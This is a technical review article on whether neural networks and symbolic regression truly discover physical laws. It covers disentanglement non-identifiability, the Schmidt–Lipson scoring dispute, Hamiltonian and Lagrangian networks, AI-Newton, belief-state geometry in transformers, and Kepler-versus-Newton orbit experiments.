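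For the pendulum they relied on independence instead, and independence is a weaker guide than it seems. Take two independent variables $z_1$ and $z_2$, each following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Both new variables have variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so the pair $u, v$ has the same distribution as $z_1, z_2$. Yet raising $z_1$ by 1 raises both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace the problem to factor analysis, which explains many measurements as weighted sums of a few hidden factors. If the factors are Gaussian, every rotation of them fits the data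 equally well.

Using other distributions does not avoid this problem, because neural networks are not limited to rotations. Two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent. But a network can also stretch each variable into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then squeeze both back into the range from 0 to 1. This turns the values 0.84 and 0.50 into 0.76 and 0.76. The new variables are again evenly spread and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones.

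Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is always possible. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ while, almost everywhere,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

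The function $f$ maps the original variables to new ones, and a change in any original variable changes all of the new ones. A decoder can undo $f$ and produce the same observations, so nobody can tell from unlabelled observations alone which set of variables is the true one. Locatello and colleagues add that recovering the true variables may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit.

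### What happened in 12,000 trained networks

They then tested six existing methods that encourage independent latent variables, including the one that SciNet adapts, on seven sets of images made from known factors such as shape, size and position. They trained each method on each set at six strengths of the penalty, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 networks. The seed fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They scored each network on how well it was disentangled, meaning that each latent variable followed a single factor.

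The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored better than a run with a good one.

Researchers also could not pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors. When settings that had scored best on one set of images were tested with a new seed on the same images and the same score, they did at least as well as a randomly chosen network in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the score was different too, hardly better than a coin toss. According to the extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a network that counts as disentangled by one score does not always count as disentangled by another.

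The percentages come from simple images and one type of architecture, so they may not carry over to pendulums. Still, they suggest that a clean plot from one trained network is weak evidence that independence produced the match. SciNet's pendulum network separated damping from spring constant even though the theorem allows mixtures that are just as independent. Something else must have favoured the separation, perhaps the noise that training adds to each latent variable individually, or a tendency of networks towards simple functions. Training the same network with many seeds would show how reliable the separation is.

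### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Moran and Aragam distinguish two solutions, restricting the form of the model and collecting richer data from different conditions. The rotated pair $u, v$ shows why these help.

Suppose the data come from two laboratories and each observation is labelled with its laboratory. In the first, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have variance 1. In the second, $z_1$ has variance 4 and $z_2$ still has variance 1. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ in the second laboratory is then $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, which is a correlation of 0.6. A learner that requires independence within each laboratory can therefore reject the rotated pair. Such labels are called auxiliary variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes them as a central remedy, provided they affect the latent variables strongly enough. Many auxiliary variables may be needed. *Learning General Causal Structures with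 Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) cites a result that requires $2n+1$ of them for $n$ latent variables, or five for two.

Correlations over time can also distinguish the original variables from the mixtures $u$ and $v$. If $z_1$ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, and $z_2$ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1, then today's $u$ has a correlation of $(0.9-0.1)/2 = 0.4$ with tomorrow's $v$, while today's $z_1$ is uncorrelated with tomorrow's $z_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ changed at the same rate, the correlation between $u$ and $v$ would also be zero, and this method would not work.

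A more direct method is to intervene on the system. Biologists can switch off a single gene in a cell and compare the cell's activity with that of untreated cells, and Moran and Aragam use such experiments as a motivating example. An intervention that changes $z_1$ alone changes both $u$ and $v$, so a learner that assumes each intervention changes only one latent variable can rule out the rotated pair. The assumption may be false, for example if a drug affects several processes in the cell.

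Other remedies concern the choice of input variables. In factor analysis, it helps if every hidden factor has at least two "anchor features", measurements that depend on that factor alone. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which measurements these are. But replacing all the measurements with their sums and differences could leave no anchor features, even though it would preserve the information. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) also lists several simultaneous views of the same object and restrictions on how the latent variables cause one another.

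All of these remedies involve further human choices, such as which label to record or which gene to switch off, but their results still depend on the data. If $z_1$ does not vary more in one laboratory than in the other, comparing the two provides no information the method can use.

Some of SciNet's designers later replaced independence with a criterion based on how the variables are used. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) ask why physicists describe a particle by its mass $m$ and charge $q$ when, in fixed units, $m+q$ and $m-q$ contain the same information. They answer that some experiments depend only on the mass and others only on the charge, but hardly any depend only on $m+q$. They therefore gave one encoder several decoders, each for a different kind of question, and penalised the number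 of latent variables passed to each decoder. With charged particles, the network separated the parameters that matter for one particle's own motion from those that matter for the interaction.

This criterion selects latent variables by what people can do with a particle, which seems a better basis than how someone happened to sample the data. It also makes the variables depend on which experiments are available. An electric field accelerates a particle in proportion to $q/m$, so physicists who only observe particles accelerating in such fields don't need mass and charge as separate quantities. J. J. Thomson's experiments in 1897, for example, gave only the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Millikan's oil-drop experiment later measured the charge.

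## How the training objective can contain the law it is said to discover

An objective that rewards a learner for satisfying an equation of mechanics can contain much of the law the learner seems to find. The best-documented dispute about this concerns a formula search rather than a neural network. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, recorded the motion of pendulums and small cars on springs and had a program search the recordings for formulas. They reported that it discovered Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

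A Hamiltonian and a Lagrangian are each a single formula from which one can calculate how a mechanical system will move. In simple systems the Hamiltonian is the total energy, kinetic plus potential, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a car of 1 kilogram on a spring, with position $x$ and velocity $v$, they might be

$$H = \tfrac12 v^2 + 3x^2, \qquad L = \tfrac12 v^2 - 3x^2.$$

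Physicists get the motion from $H$ with Hamilton's equations, where $q$ stands for a position and $p$ for a momentum, and from $L$ with the Euler–Lagrange equation:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$$

A dot means the rate of change over time. For the car, both routes give the same acceleration, $-6x$. But $H$ stays constant as the car moves and $L$ does not, so a search for constant quantities would never return $L$.

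### A score that compares slopes

Schmidt and Lipson's symbolic regression program built random formulas from the measured variables, constants, sines, cosines and basic arithmetic, kept the ones that scored well, and recombined them. Choosing the score was difficult because a program that simply rewards formulas for staying constant returns expressions like $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$, which are constant for any data. *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2010) describes several direct scores like this that failed even on points arranged in a circle. None found the circle's equation in 20 one-hour runs.

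They solved this by comparing slopes. At every moment, the recording gives the ratio between the change in $x$ and the change in $v$. A candidate formula $f$ also gives a ratio, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} / \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$, and $f$ scores well if the two ratios agree throughout the recording. With this score, the program found the circle in all 20 runs, each in less than a minute.

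Suppose the car is at $x = 1$ with velocity 2. Its position is then increasing at a rate of 2 and its velocity is falling at a rate of 6, so the measured ratio is $-1/3$. The Lagrangian gives $2/(-6) = -1/3$, which matches the measurement, while the Hamiltonian gives $2/6 = +1/3$. If someone reverses the sign of the measured ratio, the Hamiltonian matches instead. The same recording can therefore yield either formula, depending on a sign that a person chooses. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, say that they changed the signs to vary the types of law they were searching for.

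### A published score on which every formula ties

For systems with more than two variables, the supplement uses a more complicated ratio. It reasons that changing one variable usually changes another, and that the derivatives of $f$ should include this knock-on effect. For a chosen pair of variables $x$ and $y$, let $f_x$ and $f_y$ be the ordinary derivatives of $f$, and let $r$ be the ratio $dx/dy$ measured in the recording. The score then uses these two expressions in place of $f_y$ and $f_x$:

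$$D_y = f_y + r f_x, \qquad D_x = f_x + \frac{f_y}{r}$$

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, noticed that multiplying $D_x$ by $r$ gives $D_y$. Therefore $D_y/D_x$ equals the measured value $r$ for any $f$.

For example, the formula $f = x + 5y$ is meaningless, but at a moment when $r = 3$, the two expressions are $5 + 3 = 8$ and $1 + 5/3 = 8/3$, and their ratio is 3, which matches $r$ exactly. Every formula gets the best possible score, so the score cannot guide a search. The supplement works through the calculation for the energy of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) and presents the match as a sign that the method works, but any other formula would have matched too. Hillar and Sommer also plotted the score for a range of formulas on Schmidt and Lipson's own recording of the car,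 and the plot was flat.

Since the program did return textbook formulas, it presumably calculated something other than the published score. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it used ordinary derivatives, as in the version for two variables, with a sign chosen by the researchers. For a position $x$ and its velocity $v$, a perfect score then requires one of two equations:

$$\dot v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} + v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \dot v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} - v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = 0$$

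The equation with the plus sign follows from Hamilton's equations. The one with the minus sign, applied to $f = \tfrac12 mv^2 - V(x)$, where $V$ is the potential energy, becomes

$$m\dot v = -\frac{dV}{dx},$$

which is Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score incorporates laws of physics directly and that the claim of no prior knowledge "appears to be false".

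This seems right for the minus sign but too strong for the plus sign. For a single car, the left side of the plus equation is the rate of change of $f$, so any quantity that stays constant satisfies the equation. Someone who knew no mechanics might well look for such a quantity. As in any search for a constant, $H^2$ fits as well as $H$, and Hillar and Sommer suspect that only the limit on formula length led the program to $H$ itself. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing the minus equation without knowing about Lagrangians, because the quantity it selects isn't constant and has no obvious use outside mechanics.

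Even with the minus sign, the score fixes only the relation between force and potential. The potential itself still has to come from the recording, and it is $3x^2$ for the car and a multiple of $\cos\theta$ for a pendulum at angle $\theta$.

### The missing Lagrangian

Hillar and Sommer say their reconstruction may explain why Schmidt and Lipson found the Hamiltonian of the double pendulum but not its Lagrangian. The minus equation leads to Newton's law only if the kinetic energy is a sum of separate terms like $\tfrac12 mv^2$. In a double pendulum, the lower arm hangs from a moving point, so the kinetic energy also contains the product of both angular velocities, $\omega_1\omega_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, and the true Lagrangian fails the test. A caption in the supplement labels the formula that the program found as both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian. It can't be both, because the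 potential energy has opposite signs in the two. The printed formula is the energy.

However, the plus equation has the same limitation, which Hillar and Sommer do not mention. Suppose both arms are 1 metre long with 1 kilogram at the end. The upper arm is horizontal, the lower one hangs straight down, and both are turning the same way at 5 radians per second. Putting the correct energy formula into the plus equation gives −250 for the upper arm and +250 for the lower arm. These cancel, so the total energy is constant, but a score based on one pair of variables at a time would reject the formula. No other pair gives zero either. The reconstruction therefore explains the missing Lagrangian, but not how the program found the Hamiltonian.

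Hillar and Sommer submitted their findings to *Science*, which had published the original paper, but the journal rejected them. A bibliography of genetic programming lists an early version of their work, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and refers readers to a 2009 rebuttal under Schmidt's name. Schmidt and Lipson cited their own 2010 chapter in an award entry, where they repeated the claim that the system had no prior knowledge of physics.

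Schmidt and Lipson openly report that human choices other than the score also affected the result. When they supplied only the pendulum's positions, the program returned the equation of a circle. When they added velocities, it returned energy laws, and when they also added accelerations, it returned equations of motion. When they removed sine and cosine from the permitted functions, it replaced the cosine in the energy with a polynomial, $9.71\,\theta^2 - 0.70\,\theta^4$. When they supplied only fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, it returned conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when gravity hardly matters. For each system the program produced about ten formulas, and the researchers picked one by hand, using the reasonable criterion of taking the simplest formula at which accuracy jumped.

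### Building the law in on purpose

Hillar and Sommer proposed scoring formulas explicitly by Hamilton's equations or the Euler–Lagrange equation. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015) took the Euler–Lagrange approach in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*. They say that they embed the principle of least action, from which the Euler–Lagrange equation follows, and they attribute the algorithm's power to this principle.

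Hills and colleagues still had to exclude useless answers. A candidate such as $x^2\dot x$ satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation for every possible motion, so it gives no information about the system. They therefore also tested each candidate on an invented motion at constant speed and required it to score badly.

For a simulated Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring whose force isn't proportional to the displacement, the algorithm recovered the textbook Lagrangian with coefficients correct to six decimal places. For a simple pendulum it returned something else. Multiplied by 100, and without two small terms that proved unimportant, the formula was

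$$8.6\,x^2 - (3.0 + 0.41\,x^2)\,\dot x^2.$$

It was not obvious to Hills and colleagues how the learned expression related to the standard form, but it successfully predicted the pendulum's motion. When they tried removing terms, the small $x^2\dot x^2$ term proved essential. The usual approximation has an $x^4$ term instead, which this search could not produce because it allowed no variable a power above 2. So even when the objective contains the law, the learned expression may take an unfamiliar form, and here the choice of permitted terms partly explains that form.

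Neural networks can do without a list of permitted terms. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski trained a network whose only output is a number $H$ for each combination of position and momentum. The objective is the error in Hamilton's equations:

$$\left(\frac{dq}{dt} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{dp}{dt} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\right)^2$$

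One of their datasets was Schmidt and Lipson's recording of a real pendulum. Whatever the data, the learned $H$ stays constant during any motion the network predicts, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0.$$

Cranmer and colleagues introduced Lagrangian neural networks in 2020. These networks output a number $L$, and the Euler–Lagrange equation gives the accelerations from it, so they don't need momenta as input. MASS, a 2025 design, combines the two kinds of network so that researchers can compare the theories different networks learn.

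The data can still contradict the built-in law. For example, a mass on a spring with friction might follow $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = -q - 0.1p$. Hamilton's equations would then require $\partial H/\partial p = p$ and $\partial H/\partial q = q + 0.1p$. Differentiating the first equation by $q$ gives 0 and differentiating the second by $p$ gives 0.1, but the two results must be equal for any smooth $H$. No $H$ can satisfy both equations, so the training error never reaches zero. Researchers can learn from the remaining error that the system loses energy, but the network's own predictions would hide this loss.

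### What AI-Newton starts with

A more recent system again claims to work without prior physical knowledge. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, combine symbolic regression with a growing store of concepts and laws. They describe in detail what they give the system:

- Experiments: 46 simulations with balls, springs and inclined planes, with random measurement error added. The system knows which objects take part and how they are connected.
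- Starting concepts: the coordinates of each ball and a distance, the length of each spring, and the time.
- Operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, whole-number powers, and derivatives, including derivatives with respect to a position coordinate.
- Templates for concepts: a new quantity may vary over time, add something up over all objects of one type, belong permanently to one object, or be a universal constant.
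- Templates for laws: a quantity is conserved, or it always equals zero.
- Rules of research: turn conserved quantities into concepts, and when a general law fails in a new experiment, try adding a simple term to repair it.

From this, the system defined an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, in up to 1,200 trials per run. These include velocity, mass, momentum, energy conservation, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. To define mass, the system hung a ball from a fixed spring and recorded how far the spring stretched. It found that kinetic energy is conserved in collisions but not in motion on springs, so it added a term to the law for the energy stored in the spring.

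Mass and energy appear nowhere on the list, and AI-Newton could have ended up with other quantities. In this respect it has less built into it than a score that contains Newton's second law. Fang and colleagues also report that removing experiments at random doesn't prevent the important discoveries, although it changes how long they take.

But they did not vary the templates or the rule for repairing laws, and these fit the simulated world very well. The simulations contain elastic forces, gravity near the ground and gravity between celestial bodies. All three conserve energy if one counts potential energy, so a term that repairs the conservation law always exists. With friction, no function of the balls' positions and velocities would repair the law, and the system would have to abandon it or introduce heat as a new quantity.

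Fang and colleagues also note that the system defined mass in two ways, by how far a ball stretches a spring and by how fast it oscillates on one, and found the two equal. This equality of gravitational and inertial mass is an empirical fact about nature, which Newton tested with pendulums, but in a simulation it presumably holds because the programmers gave each ball a single mass.

### What prediction preserves

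Language models are trained to predict the next token, an objective that contains no law of mechanics. But this objective also affects which structure a network acquires. If two sequences of earlier tokens lead to the same predictions, training does not push the network to distinguish them. Networks trained on the board game Othello, for instance, tend to confuse different board positions that have the same legal moves.

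Mathematicians can calculate exactly which distinctions an ideal predictor must make when the data come from a hidden Markov model. Such a model has a hidden state. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then may move to another state. For example, suppose someone tosses one of two coins out of sight and announces each result. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss the person has a 10% chance of switching coins.

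A listener who starts undecided and hears "heads" should put the probability of coin A at 0.8. The coin may switch before the next toss, so the probability that the next toss uses coin A is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. This probability is the listener's belief state, which contains everything in the past that is useful for predicting the future.

| Results so far | Belief in coin A | Chance of heads next |
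|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same number of heads but lead to different beliefs, so counting heads is not enough to determine the belief. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points for all possible pasts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

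In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers acquire this pattern. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. They chose a source with three hidden states and three symbols and calculated its fractal. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol without giving it the hidden states, then fitted a linear probe from its activations to the calculated beliefs. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged during training.

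### Whether the belief geometry was found or looked for

Shai and colleagues write in their abstract that they "anticipate and then find" the belief states, and they fitted their probe to the correct beliefs. This is not necessarily a weakness, because a prediction can fail, and a fractal is a demanding prediction. However, part of the result follows from the network's success at its task. In the coin example, the chance of heads is $0.2 + 0.6b$, where $b$ is the belief in coin A. Anyone who knows the correct chance of heads can calculate $b$, so any network that predicts well must contain the belief in some form.

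Two parts of the result don't follow so easily. The first is that a linear probe is enough. A transformer's last step uses an exponential function to turn weighted sums of activations into probabilities, so the activations could have followed the logarithms of the probabilities, which would have bent the triangle.

The other concerns a source that emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. For someone who knows where in the cycle the source is, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. The two possible first bits therefore lead to the same next prediction but different beliefs about what comes later. Shai and colleagues found the beliefs for this source by combining activations from several layers, because the last layer alone did not distinguish them all. This is stronger evidence than the fractal,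 because these beliefs cannot be inferred from the network's next prediction.

The hidden states depend partly on how we describe the process. We could replace coin A with two identical coins, A1 and A2, without changing the probabilities of the announced results. The listener's belief would have an extra component, but a network could not learn about it from the data. Prediction can determine only how different pasts change the chances of future symbols.

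A 2025 follow-up, *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations*, supports this reading. Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained networks on sequences that a small model using the mathematics of quantum theory can generate, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The activations followed the geometry of the small model, both in transformers and in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. A compact geometry therefore appeared in these networks without hidden states of the ordinary kind. The researchers had again calculated in advance what to look for, which was possible only because they had written the source themselves.

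Other follow-ups found that a transformer's representations depend on more than accurate prediction. According to *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), transformers trained on a source made of several parts tend to represent each part separately. They favour this early in training even when the parts are not fully independent and separating them makes predictions less accurate, so the tendency must come partly from an inductive bias. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied single-layer transformers. Attention combines contributions from earlier tokens in parallel, whereas the listener in the coin example revises one belief after each toss. The activations deviated from the ideal belief geometry in a way that Piotrowski and colleagues could predict by adding the restrictions of attention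 to the equations for ideal prediction.

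## How architecture decides between Kepler's and Newton's account of orbits

In experiments on planetary orbits, a transformer's context length also affects which of two correct theories its activations resemble.

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Someone who knows a planet's ellipse, and where the planet is on it, can predict its motion by continuing along the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. A sun of mass $m_2$ pulls a planet of mass $m_1$ at distance $r$ with

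$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Someone who knows the planet's position and velocity can predict its motion by calculating this force and moving the planet forward in small steps. For a single planet and its sun, both methods give the same orbit.

### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network can get from Kepler's account of orbits to Newton's just by learning to predict planets' positions. A foundation model is one that people train on a large general dataset and then adapt to other tasks. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, or 20 billion tokens in total, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Half of the sequences had weekly observations and half had one every six months. They divided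 each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance between Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide.

The predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems the network had not seen. Planets hardly move in a week, so a high $R^2$ is easy to get and a comparison with a simple rule is more informative. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

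### Testing what a network generalises from

To find out which theory the network contains, if either, Vafa and colleagues tested how it adapts to new tasks. They trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on a little data from each task and observed how it filled in the rest, which shows how it tends to generalise. This test, which they call an inductive bias probe, compares only the network's answers, whereas the probes described earlier read a network's activations.

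The simplest example is a walk along a line of five positions. The walk starts at position 1, and each token is a move: left, right or stay. Moving left is illegal at position 1, and moving right is illegal at position 5. The test goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in random walks.
2. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 walks, each with the label of the position where it ends.
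3. Record the labels that the network predicts for new walks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The walks "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at position 3. A network that generalises from position should therefore give them the same label every time. Walks that end at different positions should get different labels about half the time. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label predicted for walk $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the position where the walk ends, the two scores are

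$$P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big] \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big].$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did well on lines with very few positions and worse as the lines got longer.

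In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board, and the state is the whole board. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were only 0.70 and 0.62.

### Merging states that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by which next moves they allow. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. The transformer's score for telling positions apart was 0.63 for pairs that allow the same moves and 0.71 for other pairs. In Othello the figures were 0.46 and 0.63, and the gap appeared in all five types of network they tested. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board after a series of moves, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

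But the networks must still distinguish these states somehow, because they predicted legal moves on the five-position line 100% of the time. Those predictions depend on position, since someone at position 3 can go left twice and someone at position 2 only once. The low scores show that the networks do not readily use the position when they learn a new task from 100 examples.

The Othello scores are also harder to interpret because the test gives every board an independent random label, even when two boards differ by a single tile. A network that tends to give similar boards similar labels will do badly, although that tendency is useful for most real questions about a board. Training on 20 million games lowered the transformer's score for telling boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62, but raised its accuracy at learning which player has more tiles from 75% to 96%. So the network had learned something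 about the board that the scores do not measure. Across the five types of network, however, better scores did tend to go with better results on new tasks.

### Five false laws of gravity

In Newton's theory, the state of an orbit consists of the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose answers were weighted sums of these numbers. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

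They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, using the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for others. They did this for five random samples of predictions and got a different formula each time:

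| Sample | Strength of the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas do not contain distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force weakens by a factor of 900 when a planet moves from 1 AU to 30 AU. The search could have found the right answer, because symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples when Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that looks up the two most similar known states.

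Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, so it seems more likely that those predictions follow no short law and that the search, which must return a short formula, returned whichever one happened to fit each sample best. The results are therefore weak evidence that the network contains five other laws, though they are good evidence that it didn't generalise by Newton's law.

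Another problem with the task is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the coordinates do not reveal. In the simulation the planets do not affect one another and the star hardly moves, so a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. Vafa and colleagues only partly solved this problem. They included two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the ratio of their distances to the centre of mass gives the ratio of their masses. This network did badly too, and symbolic regression returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

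Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results in a small test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining force values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces.

### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is random before training. Two neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

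Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had published and fitted a linear probe from each bin's embedding to its true coordinate. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.86, but because the coordinates are spread over 100 AU, its typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues drew a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

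Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, since calculating a force requires a distance. That is probably too strong. The network's predictions are off by far less than 11 AU, so it must tell nearby bins apart in some way that a weighted sum of the embeddings misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a more complicated form.

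They then trained small transformers on simple waves to find out what makes a good map appear. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped, but using fewer bins helped a lot.

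A simpler remedy is to give the network the coordinates themselves and train it to minimise the squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that when a network predicts many steps ahead, using its own predictions as inputs, small errors accumulate until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off. They prevented this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data.

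### What two positions leave to compute

This network still did not represent the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then shortened its context to two positions, for a reason that follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the planet's position, $v$ its velocity, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between observations. If $\Delta t$ is small, the next and the previous positions are approximately

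$$r_{\text{next}} \approx r + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2, \qquad r_{\text{prev}} \approx r - v\,\Delta t + \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2.$$

Adding these removes the velocity:

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r - r_{\text{prev}} + a\,\Delta t^2.$$

The network receives $r$ and $r_{\text{prev}}$, so it only has to compute the acceleration. In the units Liu and colleagues use, the acceleration is $1/r^2$ towards the Sun and $\Delta t$ is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ and is now at $(1, 0)$. Without the acceleration, the rule predicts $(1.020, 0.199)$. The acceleration adds $-1 \times 0.04$ to the first coordinate, giving $(0.980, 0.199)$, which is correct to three decimal places.

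Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on the same kind of orbits. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the properties of the ellipse: its longer and shorter half-axes, and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach to the Sun, with a length that shows how elongated the orbit is. The last column of the table converts each $R^2$ into a typical error, as a fraction of the quantity's spread.

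| Context length | Quantity | $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Force | about 0.999 | 3% |
| 2 | Ellipse | about 0.9 | 32% |
| 100 | Force | about 0.9 | 32% |
| 100 | Ellipse | about 0.998 | 4% |

The change between these two lengths was gradual. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicts better, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise. The amount of noise that worked best in training was an error of 0.1 in each position. A velocity estimated from two such positions is off by about 0.7, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. A network that sees a hundred positions can average out most of this error.

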